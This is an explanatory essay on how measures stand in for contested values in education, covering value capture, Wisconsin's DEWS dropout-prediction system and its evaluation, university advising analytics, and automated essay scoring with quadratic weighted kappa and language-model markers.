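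Words, like numbers, can hide disagreement about values. Ladd and colleagues recall that the social scientist Christopher Jencks suspected equal educational opportunity stays popular because everyone can define it differently without realising how deep the differences go. A measure can expose such differences. Two governors who both favour "equity" may not discover that they disagree until somebody proposes a formula. When Nevada wrote its definition of an at-risk pupil into law, critics had a specific definition to attack. *Decisional value scores* (Waters, Mapp and Honenberger, 2024) counts clearer goals and less ambiguity among the benefits of quantifying ethical values, while accepting that the values may remain contestable and that the numbers are often only partial proxies. A measure is most likely to hide disagreement when an institution gives a narrow measure a broad name, such as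 "need" for a predicted chance of failing. Readers then see a word that everyone supports and a figure that looks exact, and may overlook the choice to use that figure to represent that word. Mouser, writing on the Blog of the APA, calls fairness metrics that work in this way "sites of imagined moral consensus".

### When people start to aim at the measure

A measure can also change what people do, and perhaps what they care about. Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more heavily institutions rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

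American law schools are a well-studied case. Before *U.S. News & World Report* began to rank them, students often chose a school by reading about its mission, visiting and talking to people. Some schools concentrated on academic research, others on corporate law, and others on serving the local community or under-represented groups. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) builds on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into the effects of the rankings. The ranking depends most on new students' college grades and admission test scores, and on how many graduates find jobs. Schools that followed their own missions usually fell in the ranking, then lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their original missions and redesigned their admissions and teaching around the ranking. The magazine had in effect decided what a good law school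 was, although nobody had given it authority over legal education.

The evidence that the schools changed their conduct is fairly strong, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other pressures in the same years. The evidence does not show that the people who ran the schools changed their minds, since a dean could cut a programme for local tenants and regret it. Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, treats the schools as a case of bad incentives but thinks many of the students were affected differently, because they seemed to care about the ranking itself.

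Nguyen calls this *value capture*. It happens when a person or group with rich, subtle or still-forming values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adjusted to their circumstances. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which he says that, in the last stage, "the simplified version takes over." A person can use a measure without being captured by it. An applicant who wants to work on immigration reform may look at the rankings because a well-known school would give her influence, then choose a lower-ranked one with better training for activists. She has been captured only if getting into the highest-ranked school has become her aim.

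In a less obvious form, *application capture*, people still describe their values as before but use the number to apply them. Nguyen's example is an academic who still says he cares about truth and understanding but judges his articles by their citation counts. A teacher who says she wants pupils to love reading but judges the success of the year by their test scores would be in the same position.

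The evidence about the students is weaker than the evidence about the schools. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions between prospective students and concluded that a majority cared directly about rank. But as Nguyen acknowledges, employers care about rank too, so a student who wants a good job may write much the same things as one who has made rank her goal. People who discuss their applications online may also be more preoccupied with rankings than other applicants.

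A case from outside education separates values from incentives somewhat better. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen cites, the committee behind the index issued it with a long report on how complicated quality of life is, and stated clearly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Readers largely ignored the report. Governments became very keen to climb the ranking, even though doing so brought no concrete reward. Prestige may have motivated them, but the episode still counts against the idea that disclosure will solve the problem.

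Nguyen thinks the difficulty would remain even with better metrics, because large institutions need numbers that people can use without knowing the background. A teacher commenting on essays can tell a nursing student how the argument bears on hospital work and tell a future journalist to write more clearly, but an admissions officer cannot average those comments or sort 5,000 applicants by them. Nguyen cites research by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who argue that American schools standardised grades mainly to make them more usable for administrators and employers. A grade may serve those purposes well and still be a poor basis for a student's own idea of a good education. Nguyen accepts that capture can have benefits, such as clear feedback and motivation. None of his evidence comes from schools that use AI systems, but such systems can show pupils and teachers a score every day, whereas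 a magazine ranking appears once a year.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on aims

There is a serious case for not trying to settle disagreements about values. The legal scholar Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on modest reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. He considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extends the idea to democratic discussion, and opens with a passage in which John Stuart Mill says that people who differ in their "ultimate standard" often agree on secondary ends.

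Suppose a primary school proposes to check every six-year-old's reading and give extra lessons to those who cannot read a simple sentence. One governor wants the children to get good jobs, another wants them to read scripture, and a third wants them to enjoy novels. All three can vote for the plan. If they first had to agree on the purpose of education, the children might wait much longer for the lessons. The governors are not deceiving each other, since they know that they differ and have decided that it does not matter for this vote.

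Delay also does harm, because a school that leaves its twelve tutoring places empty while a committee debates the meaning of need helps no one. Gallie raises the possibility that people who learn a dispute can never end may give up on persuasion and try to crush their opponents. He does not consider this a decisive objection, partly because people who reason only when they expect to win were never very reasonable. But it is fair to ask what an open argument would achieve. If one reading programme has produced good results and another has shown no benefit, Ladd and colleagues would simply choose the one that works.

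Sunstein's defence is narrower than it first appears. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on abstract formulations, such as equality under the law, from agreement on particular practices. The governors who approved the reading lessons agreed on a practice. A school board that agrees to help "those who need it" has agreed only on a formulation. If it then buys a ranking without asking what the software predicts, the supplier has chosen the practice on the board's behalf.

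The defence works best where people with different aims would make the same choice. Alexandrova recommends checking whether a result holds under each of the rival definitions, and consulting the people concerned if it does not. For example, someone who gives test scores a weight of 0.7 and someone who gives them 0.95 both prefer policy X to policy Y, so they have no practical reason to argue about the difference. If the choice were instead between Y and a policy that raised scores by 6 and belonging by 4, Y would lose at every weight, so debating the value of belonging would not change the decision.

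The defence fails when rival aims would lead to choosing different children, as in Nevada's dispute over whether the extra money is meant to help students graduate or to help students in poverty. An agreement is also worth little to people who had no part in it and are made worse off by it.

Even a good agreement about a measure can stop holding when a school uses the measure for something new. The governors who approved a reading check for allocating lessons did not agree to rank teachers by it. If the school starts doing so, Campbell's law gives them reason to expect distorted results. Teachers under pressure may drill the sentences in the check, and the results will then be weaker evidence of whether children can get jobs, read scripture or enjoy novels.

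A school can quickly find out whether its staff agree. Before buying the ranking, the head with twelve tutoring places could ask staff to list the twelve pupils most likely to fail and the twelve they think would gain most from a tutor, though the second list would involve some guesswork. If eleven names appeared on both lists, staff would have only one place to argue about. With only four names in common, they would disagree about eight places, and buying the ranking would settle those in favour of the staff who wanted to go by risk.

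## Dropout prediction and on-time graduation

Early warning systems rank students by risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of US public schools had one by 2015. Evidence that they helped was limited. In a federal trial that randomly assigned 73 schools to use an early warning system or go without, a year of use slightly reduced chronic absence but had no visible effect on suspensions or low grades. Perdomo and colleagues studied Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state ran from 2012 to 2023.

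The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reports that in 2011 Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million to give directly to struggling school districts. The governor instead cut nearly $800 million from public schools over two years, including the money for these grants. The following year, the department began piloting DEWS.

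### How Wisconsin scored its pupils

DEWS used more than 40 pieces of information about each pupil. Some covered the previous year, including attendance, suspensions, changes of school, and state reading and maths scores. Others were demographic, including race, gender, disability and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch. A third set described the pupil's year group, including its size and average test scores. Each year, the department trained new models on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew. To score eighth-graders, who are about 13, in 2020–21, it used records of pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

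Each pupil received a score from 0 to 100. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains a score of 60 as meaning that 60 per cent of similar pupils in earlier years graduated within four years of starting high school. The score came with a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and the department turned the two numbers into a label:

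- high risk, if the score plus the margin was below 78.5;
- low risk, if the score minus the margin was above 78.5;
- moderate risk, if 78.5 fell in between.

Perdomo and colleagues report that the department chose a threshold of 78.5 to get a suitable balance of pupils in each category. With a margin of 3, a pupil who scored 75 was high risk, one who scored 77 was moderate and one who scored 82 was low. About 6 per cent of pupils were moderate risk and 11 per cent were high risk, so "high risk" meant something like "in the 11 per cent whom schools should look at first".

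Twice a year, schools received a list of their pupils, each labelled green, yellow or red. High-school counsellors mainly used the list to decide which new arrivals to consider first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk pupils but did not require it, and schools could set their own threshold. Training was poor, and one superintendent told The Markup that the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'"

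### Accurate rankings and false alarms

Perdomo and colleagues compared the risk labels of roughly 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils did, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70 per cent of high-risk pupils. The scores had an AU-ROC of 0.80, which means that a randomly chosen pupil who graduated on time had a better score than a randomly chosen pupil who did not about 80 per cent of the time.

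According to The Markup, the same system is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicts that a pupil won't graduate on time. Although the two accounts sound different, both imply that most high-risk pupils graduated. The department applied the high-risk label to pupils whose estimated chance of graduating was as high as 75 per cent, so the label didn't mean that a pupil would probably fail to graduate, and many false alarms were inevitable. Lowering that threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more of the pupils who went on to drop out.

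Their findings on race are harder to reconcile. Drawing partly on unpublished research by the department, The Markup reports that DEWS was wrong at significantly greater rates for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found that its scores were closer to the true graduation rates for non-White pupils. Both can be true, because there are two ways to count false alarms, as an invented example shows:

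| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pupils with a high-risk label | 50 | 400 |
| Labelled pupils who graduate | 40 | 270 |
| All pupils who graduate | 960 | 830 |
| Share of labelled pupils who graduate | 80% | 68% |
| Share of graduates who had a label | 4% | 33% |

A larger share of labels are wrong in group A, but future graduates in group B are about eight times as likely as those in group A to be labelled. The Markup's comparison is compatible with the other finding if it concerns the share of graduates who were labelled, but would be hard to reconcile with it if it concerned the share of labelled pupils who graduated. Fairness measures like these tend to conflict when groups graduate at different rates.

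The more accurate scores for non-White pupils could also put them at a disadvantage. DEWS underestimated almost every pupil's chance of graduating, but more so for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80 per cent, White pupils scored around 35 and non-White pupils closer to 60. A school that started with the lowest-scoring pupils would therefore have reached the White pupils first, although both groups faced the same risk.

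Whether a low score harms a pupil depends on what schools do with it. If it brings tutoring, pupils whose risk DEWS understated lose out, whereas if it mostly brings suspicion, the harm falls mainly on pupils it wrongly flagged. Middle schools in the city of Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. Kennise Perry, who went to school in Milwaukee and then in a mostly White suburb, told The Markup that labelling children high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance". In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin write that it felt wrong for their skin colour to affect the label, an objection that would apply even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

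### Whether the label helped pupils graduate

A good early warning should become less accurate when schools act on it, because pupils who get help in time will graduate. Comparing high-risk pupils with everyone else can't show whether the help worked, because high-risk pupils were less likely to graduate to begin with.

Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design*, which treats a cut-off as a natural experiment. With a margin of 3 added, a pupil who scored 75.4 reached 78.4 and was labelled high risk, while one who scored 75.6 reached 78.6 and was labelled moderate risk. Such a small difference is mostly luck, so the two pupils should be alike in everything except their label. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label is the most likely cause.

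The researchers took the 1,888 pupils whose score plus margin, u, was within one point of the cut-off, t. They fitted a straight line to the graduation results on each side of it:

Y = α + τH + γ(u − t) + β(u − t)H

Y is 1 if a pupil graduated on time and 0 otherwise. H is 1 if the pupil's label was high-risk and 0 if it was moderate-risk. The terms with γ and β let the lines have different slopes. The gap between the lines at the cut-off is τ, the estimated effect of the label.

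The label's estimated effect on the graduation rate was 4.8 percentage points, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have helped a great deal, done nothing or done slight harm. Moving from the low-risk to the moderate-risk label had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, and that interval also included zero. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that DEWS had "no effect" on high-risk pupils, but the results do not rule one out.

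Pupils on either side of the cut-off had similar attendance and backgrounds, as the method requires. But the estimate fell to 2.4 points when the researchers included pupils within two points of the cut-off, and rose to 5.7 when they narrowed the range to half a point.

The method also has limits that more data would not remove. It estimates the effect only for pupils near the cut-off, so it can't show the effect on a pupil who scored 30. It could also miss a real benefit if counsellors went by the scores and ignored the labels, because they would then have treated pupils with 75.4 and 75.6 alike. Perdomo and colleagues ran a second test to look for wider effects. Adding DEWS scores and labels to a model that already had all the other data barely improved its predictions of who graduated. They warn that this test may have missed wider effects because the scores had too little year-to-year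 variation that was unrelated to the pupils.

### Predicting risk and choosing whom to help

A school could not use even a clear average effect to identify which pupils would gain most from help. The researchers estimated that the high-risk label had almost no effect on graduation for girls, but raised it by 1.8 points for non-White pupils and 2.8 points for pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunch. The interval for girls ran from about −10 to +10 points. Since years of statewide records did not give a precise estimate for girls as a group, a counsellor has little hope of using them to estimate the benefit for one girl.

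This is a practical argument for ranking by risk. Liu and colleagues cite research on anti-poverty programmes that uses the terms "targeting on deprivation" for this approach and "targeting on impact" for ranking by expected benefit. Wisconsin's department seems to have adopted targeting on deprivation by default rather than on principle, since a system that predicts graduation can only rank pupils by their chance of graduating.

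By 2020, DEWS's training data included pupils who had received DEWS labels. Any help those labels brought would have made later pupils look safer, so DEWS did not measure the risk pupils would face without help. The distortion was probably modest, given the size of the estimated effect, but it would grow as the help got better.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan question the legitimacy of making important decisions about people with algorithms that optimise predictive accuracy. DEWS illustrates one reason for concern, because its rankings were fairly accurate but nobody could show that they had helped any pupil graduate. People usually defend accuracy on the grounds that it leads to better decisions, but that claim needs separate evidence.

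All four are also among the many co-authors of Liu and colleagues' paper, which is more constructive. It proposes that institutions treat a new predictive model as a change of policy, and judge it by its effect on people's lives compared with other uses of the same money. It also points out that one prediction can support very different actions. In American courts, a forecast that a defendant will miss a hearing may lead to jail, electronic monitoring or supportive services. A pupil's dropout score could likewise lead to a tutor or a separate classroom, so a parent who knows the score is accurate still can't tell whether to welcome it.

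A counsellor with 300 new pupils might reply that she has to start with someone, and that an accurate list is better than alphabetical order. That is fair if the labels do no harm and no simpler list would work as well.

### Helping pupils or funding schools

Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on information about both pupils and their surroundings, and a simpler one only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local income. They then selected the 11 per cent of pupils least likely to graduate according to each model. In the full model's group, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent in the simpler model's group.

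The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If help raised the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any pupil not already almost certain to graduate, giving it to 1,000 pupils from either list would produce about 50 more graduates. This argument depends on help working equally well for both groups, which the researchers assume but do not test. They think the school-based group might respond better because it had better attendance and test scores. Help designed for chronic truants could work better for the other group.

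The lists are also equivalent only if the aim is to produce as many extra graduates as possible. Of every 1,000 pupils on the individual list, 390 did not graduate on time, compared with 320 on the school-based list. Someone who wants to reach the pupils most at risk has a reason to prefer the individual list, even if it leads to no more graduations.

School-based targeting works in Wisconsin because rich and poor pupils mostly attend different schools. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 per cent of its dropouts. Over two-thirds of the pupils at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90 per cent qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that the result would hold in places like New York City. The approach also misses struggling pupils in successful schools, although the researchers expect those schools to have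 more staff time to help them.

Whether a system lists pupils or schools affects which remedies people consider. Alongside the overall label, DEWS rated each pupil on attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results, which the department called "malleable domains". These ratings lead a counsellor to ask how the pupil could change. A list of schools could lead the state to consider smaller classes or better buildings, and would suit the kind of grants the department asked for in 2011.

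Using data about whole schools or districts would avoid labelling individual children by race. García Mathewson, in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, quotes Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology on the US legal standard, which requires a government's use of race to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout may be a compelling interest, but using race for that purpose is hard to justify without evidence that the system prevents dropout. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union recommends school- or district-level data wherever it would serve the purpose.

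### After the dashboard closed

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew DEWS scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to district administrators, it called the withdrawal a pause while it explored tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students, and did not mention race or accuracy.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction does not seem to have introduced another predictive system. Its *Early Warning Systems* page still says that the department is evaluating the future of these systems, and advises districts to use local data. The department's *WISEdash for Districts Absenteeism Early Warning Dashboard* describes a simpler tool that schools can also use. The tool counts a pupil as at high risk of chronic absence after 10 absences in a school year and at medium risk after six. Its instructions tell schools to use it alongside DEWS, so it is not strictly a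 replacement. Missed days are a cruder guide to a pupil's prospects, but a counsellor can explain the rule to a parent in one sentence, and the parent can check the count.

Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached 92 per cent in 2024–25, the highest since the state adopted its current measure in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Pupils who graduated on time that year were in eighth grade in 2020–21, and the state had finished scoring their year group by the time it withdrew DEWS, so the rate is not evidence that schools did better without the system.

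### What counts as graduating or being ready

DEWS put pupils who drop out in the same category as those who take more than four years to graduate. A girl who arrived from abroad at 15 and needed a fifth year to learn English and finish her courses would therefore count as a failure, while a boy who could barely follow a tenancy agreement would count as a success if he finished on time.

Graduating on time matters because many jobs require a diploma, and a pupil who falls behind may never get one. It is also easy to record and happens fairly soon. By contrast, a model that predicted whether eighth-graders would have a decent job at 25 would have to learn from people who left eighth grade more than a decade ago, when schools and employers may have been quite different. But graduating on time is not the same as learning or getting a good start in adult life, and a state that cares about all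 three has to decide what to do when the three criteria identify different pupils.

Wisconsin's other early warning system involved a bolder value judgement, because it was meant to predict "college and career readiness" partly by estimating whether a pupil would start a four-year degree in the first autumn after high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts College and Career Readiness Early Warning System (CCREWS) Dashboards* explains that pupils with at least a 50 per cent chance of doing so were rated "Ready" on this measure, and the rest "Not Ready". The same page acknowledges that many students who could attend a four-year college choose a job, the military or a two-year college. A capable 13-year-old whose record resembled those of future electricians could therefore have been rated "Not Ready", even though the measure was supposed to cover readiness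 for a career. Better data would have made the prediction of her choice more accurate, but the label would have been just as unsuitable.

### Advisers and university retention

Universities use similar models to predict which students will leave or fail. The most encouraging evidence comes from Georgia State University, which took part in a trial of Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). The programme combined software that flagged students at risk with regular reviews of their degree plans and early help from advisers. The university randomly assigned 520 new students to MAAPS and 517 to its usual advising. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the graduation rate after six years was 7 percentage points higher in the MAAPS group.

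It is hard to know how much the software contributed, because the trial compared two whole packages of advising. MAAPS students also had specially trained advisers who looked after about 150 students each, half the university's usual 300. None of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit. Many could not keep enough advisers, and some had trouble assigning each student to a main adviser from a central office. Schechtman and colleagues conclude that universities that buy such systems to save on staff are unlikely to get Georgia State's results.

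They also examined whether advisers acted on information that the university's records lacked. They paired students with nearly identical records and repeatedly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs at random. If advisers had relied only on the records, the swaps should not have weakened the link between the actions and how students later fared. For five of the 20 types of action, the real link was stronger than almost all the shuffled ones. These five types made up two-thirds of the advisers' actions.

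This does not show that two-thirds of the advice was expert, because the method cannot be used to determine whether advice helped. Some of the links have simpler explanations. Students whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to enrol the next term, but students who ask for a schedule usually plan to return already. Other actions, such as telling a student to book an appointment, were associated with lower grades, probably because advisers followed up with students who were in trouble.

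The advisers' notes are more convincing. One adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together for a student who could not walk far. Another learned that a student had missed an appointment while sorting out a financial-aid refund that had gone to the wrong bank. A risk model might have flagged either student, but it would not have identified how to help. The researchers had no record of the risk scores, so they could not determine how often advisers overruled the software.

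The notes also show how a student's interests can differ from the university's. One student planned to transfer to Georgia Tech after earning 30 credits. The adviser explained that not every computer science course would count there and told the student to find out which ones did. This was good advice, but if it worked, Georgia State would lose a student. Schechtman and colleagues observe that other students leave because of family circumstances or for a valuable opportunity, and that good advising may therefore not always raise retention.

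Students and universities often want the same thing, since most people who enrol hope to graduate. But a university that counts retention as success gains whenever a fee-paying student stays, even if that student would do better elsewhere. A student who returns for a second year and then drops out improves the first-year retention figures, although she has paid for another year and still has no degree.

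Counting graduation from any university would be fairer to students who transfer, but it would still ignore whether students graduate in the subject they wanted. When a pre-nursing student reported trouble with maths, an adviser explained the grades that nursing required, trying not to be discouraging. Moving such a student to an easier subject might well raise the chance of graduating on time. If the student switched and graduated, the university would count that as a success, even if the student had enrolled to become a nurse. Schechtman and colleagues cite an investigation by The Markup that found many universities using race to predict success, which could lead advisers to steer minority students into "easier" subjects.

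## Automated essay marking and agreement with human markers

Developers of marking software use agreement with human markers as a value proxy for writing quality because they can't check an essay's quality against a later outcome. A state, by contrast, can check a dropout prediction a few years later by looking up who graduated.

Schools already use such software. Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, reports that Singapore's education ministry has built Markly, a tool that helps teachers give detailed feedback on geography essays. The ministry is piloting it in English, history and social studies.

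### From an essay to a mark

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) describes early scoring engines that measured features of the text, such as essay length, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. To build one, a developer collected essays that people had already marked and used regression to find the feature weights that best reproduced those marks. The engine then scored a new essay by calculating the weighted sum of its features. Later engines used neural networks, which work out their own features, but they too learned to imitate human marks.

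A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can mark essays without marked examples. A teacher gives it the essay and the marking criteria and asks for a score from 1 to 6. The model may have learned a lot about good writing, but nobody has shown it how this exam's markers use the scale.

Researchers judge both kinds of system by how well their scores agree with those of human markers. Kucia and colleagues treat the human score as the "ground truth", but accept that a single true score is hard to define for an essay. Markers disagree with one another, and the same marker may score an essay differently on another day.

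### Quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of essays that get the same mark from the program and the human. A program can do well on this measure without reading the essays. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out that giving every essay the most common mark can be 60 per cent accurate or more.

Most researchers instead use *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), a statistic for how closely two markers agree, which penalises large differences more heavily. On a scale with K possible marks, the formula is:

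QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got mark i from the human and mark j from the program. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the program's marks were shuffled at random among the essays. The weight wᵢⱼ is proportional to the square of the difference between the two marks, so a two-mark error counts four times as much as a one-mark error. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than shuffling scores 0. A common standard for using a system in real exams is 0.70.

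Suppose a teacher marks ten essays on a six-point scale and gives them 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 6. A program matches her on the first seven but cannot tell the last three apart, so it must give them the same mark. The table shows what happens if that mark is 4, 5 or 6. The penalties are sums of squared differences, without division by (K − 1)² because that would not change the result.

| Mark for the last three essays | Exact matches out of 10 | Actual penalty | Penalty expected from shuffling | QWK |
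|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 18.4 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 25.0 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 37.6 | 0.79 |

The program does best by giving all three essays a 5, a mark the teacher gave to none of them. To give the best essay its 6, the program would also have to give a 6 to the two essays that deserved a 4, and the squared penalty for those two errors would outweigh the gain. When top marks are rare and hard to recognise, a program that maximises QWK may never award one.

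A developer at a large education company described to Guerdan and colleagues an essay-scoring model that almost never gave full marks, because the team had optimised it for quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) on a six-point scale. Some students wrote 30 to 60 attempts at an essay trying to get a 6. The team eventually switched to a measure that balanced accuracy against some chance of full marks. This made the tool worse by the usual standard, but the team had decided that a student who keeps improving an essay should be able to reach the top of the scale.

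Cautious marking does not always raise QWK. In the table, giving the three essays a 4 produces the most exact matches but the lowest QWK. This is because QWK compares the penalty for disagreement with the penalty expected if the marks were shuffled, which is small when the marks vary little. QWK therefore cannot be the only reason a program bunches its marks in the middle.

Squaring the size of each disagreement, as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does, is a value judgement. It counts one essay that is two marks out the same as four that are one mark out, which would seem wrong to a pupil who fails by one mark. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes that this fixed penalty need not reflect what the marks mean or what matters for teaching. The same QWK can also describe very different performance. In *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024), a model had a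 QWK of 0.721 on each of two sets of essays, but its marks were exactly right for 65 per cent of one set and 29 per cent of the other, which had a longer scale.

### Essay length as a rival to language models

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (November 2026), Rangel and Davalos tested language models on 1,000 argumentative essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 16. Human markers had scored the essays from 1 to 6. Eighteen open-weight models, which a school could run on its own computers, received the official marking criteria and no examples. Agreement with the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.604 for the best model and 0.481 for the median, compared with 0.745 between human markers on these essays.

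The models' marks were more bunched than those of human markers, with 97 per cent at 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 per cent for humans. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans had given a 6, and 2.15 to those that humans had given a 1. The models' marks also correlated less with word count, at 0.42 for the median model compared with 0.73 for human markers.

Rangel and Davalos then tried *calibration*, which uses a small set of human-marked essays to learn where each mark should begin on the human scale. For comparison, they also calibrated marks based only on each essay's word count. With 100 marked essays, word count alone reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models with or without calibration. Even with 25, it reached 0.648. Combining word count with the average mark of the three best models gave 0.716 with 25 marked essays and 0.758 with 100, slightly above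 the agreement between humans.

Four commercial models marked only the first 50 essays. Without calibration, Claude Fable 5.1's agreement with human markers was 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.734, so the best models may now predict human marks at least as well as word count does. But with so few essays, the 95 per cent interval for Fable 5.1 ran from 0.59 to 0.85.

The combined method gives length a great deal of influence. In one version that Rangel and Davalos fitted, an essay's score before rounding was:

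score = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model mark) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

Doubling the number of words adds 1.39 × ln 2, or nearly one mark. To gain as much through quality, a pupil would have to raise the average model mark by about 1.7. Pupils who know the formula therefore have an incentive to write longer essays.

Human marks may follow length so closely because longer essays are better, since a pupil who has more evidence and develops an argument needs more words. Or markers may be impressed by a full page. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody padded or trimmed the essays and asked people to mark them again. But if markers reward length, a program gets a higher QWK by copying their bias than by avoiding it. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models that give length less weight may be closer to what the marking criteria describe. They advise against using length to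 score essays for important decisions, and recommend reporting how well length alone agrees with human marks, so that readers can see how much agreement a model adds.

Beating 0.745 does not make a program better than a human marker either. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that agreement between humans can understate the highest score a program could reach. Two human markers disagree because both make errors, but a perfect program would disagree with a person only because of that person's errors. In the standard theory of test scores, if two equally reliable markers correlate at 0.745, a perfect program would correlate with either of them at about 0.86, the square root of 0.745.

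### Padding and spelling

Older engines were easy to fool. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) reports that models' scores and confidence often stayed the same after researchers altered as much as a quarter of an answer. Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a language-model system in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, and it did much better. The system scores short answers about how a student would handle a situation, such as a quarrel between two leaders of a group project. The language model identifies relevant features in the answer, and a regression turns them into a score from 1 to 5.

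Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and scored them again. The original answers averaged 3.11. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average to 2.82, although an earlier study of a different kind of system had found that duplication raised scores by nearly a mark on a six-point scale. Adding a sentence that restated the scenario left the average almost unchanged at 3.12, and adding a stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental raised it to 3.28. With random errors in 30 per cent of the characters, enough to make a sentence barely legible, answers still averaged 2.98. When the researchers matched answers with questions about a different skill, the average fell to 1.69.

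This shows that a system can avoid rewarding padding, but the answers averaged only 54 words, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. Whether the spelling result is good also depends on what the test is for. The designers wanted to assess skills such as teamwork, so they decided not to count spelling, but a system that overlooked spelling errors would be useless in a language exam. Kucia and colleagues found that other language models, by contrast, often marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did.

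### Harsh and lenient models

Two markers can rank essays in the same order while one gives much lower marks throughout. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for such differences among 12 language models. The August study was pre-registered, meaning its hypotheses and methods were fixed before data collection began. The models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and most also marked 1,400 American essays.

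On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below. Yet all 12 models' marks had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. On the American essays, the models' average marks differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while those of two trained human markers differed by about 1 per cent.

Judged against the human marks, one harsh model wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays at a pass mark of 600. A fixed adjustment estimated from 100 human-marked essays cut that to 10 per cent, but the model then wrongly passed another 16 per cent, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions without human help.

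Updating a model also changed the marks it gave. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, so a school that updated its software between two tests could have mistaken the change for a sharp decline in pupils' writing. The results did not support two of the study's hypotheses: that correcting for harshness would reliably change which models agreed best with human markers, and that updates would shift marks without changing agreement. Agreement also changed in four of the five updates.

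Sunkavalli also warns that human error can make a program's marks look bunched. If a marker mistakenly gives an essay a 6, a program that correctly gives it a 5 will seem to undervalue strong work. After allowing for this, the study found clear bunching in two of the four sets of American essays, none in a third and the opposite in the fourth, a set of long narratives. But human error is unlikely to explain all the bunching that Rangel and Davalos found. If human markers' agreement of 0.745 reflects their reliability, a perfect program's marks would be about 86 per cent as spread out as theirs, but the median model's were only 62 per cent as spread out.

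### The same models at three universities

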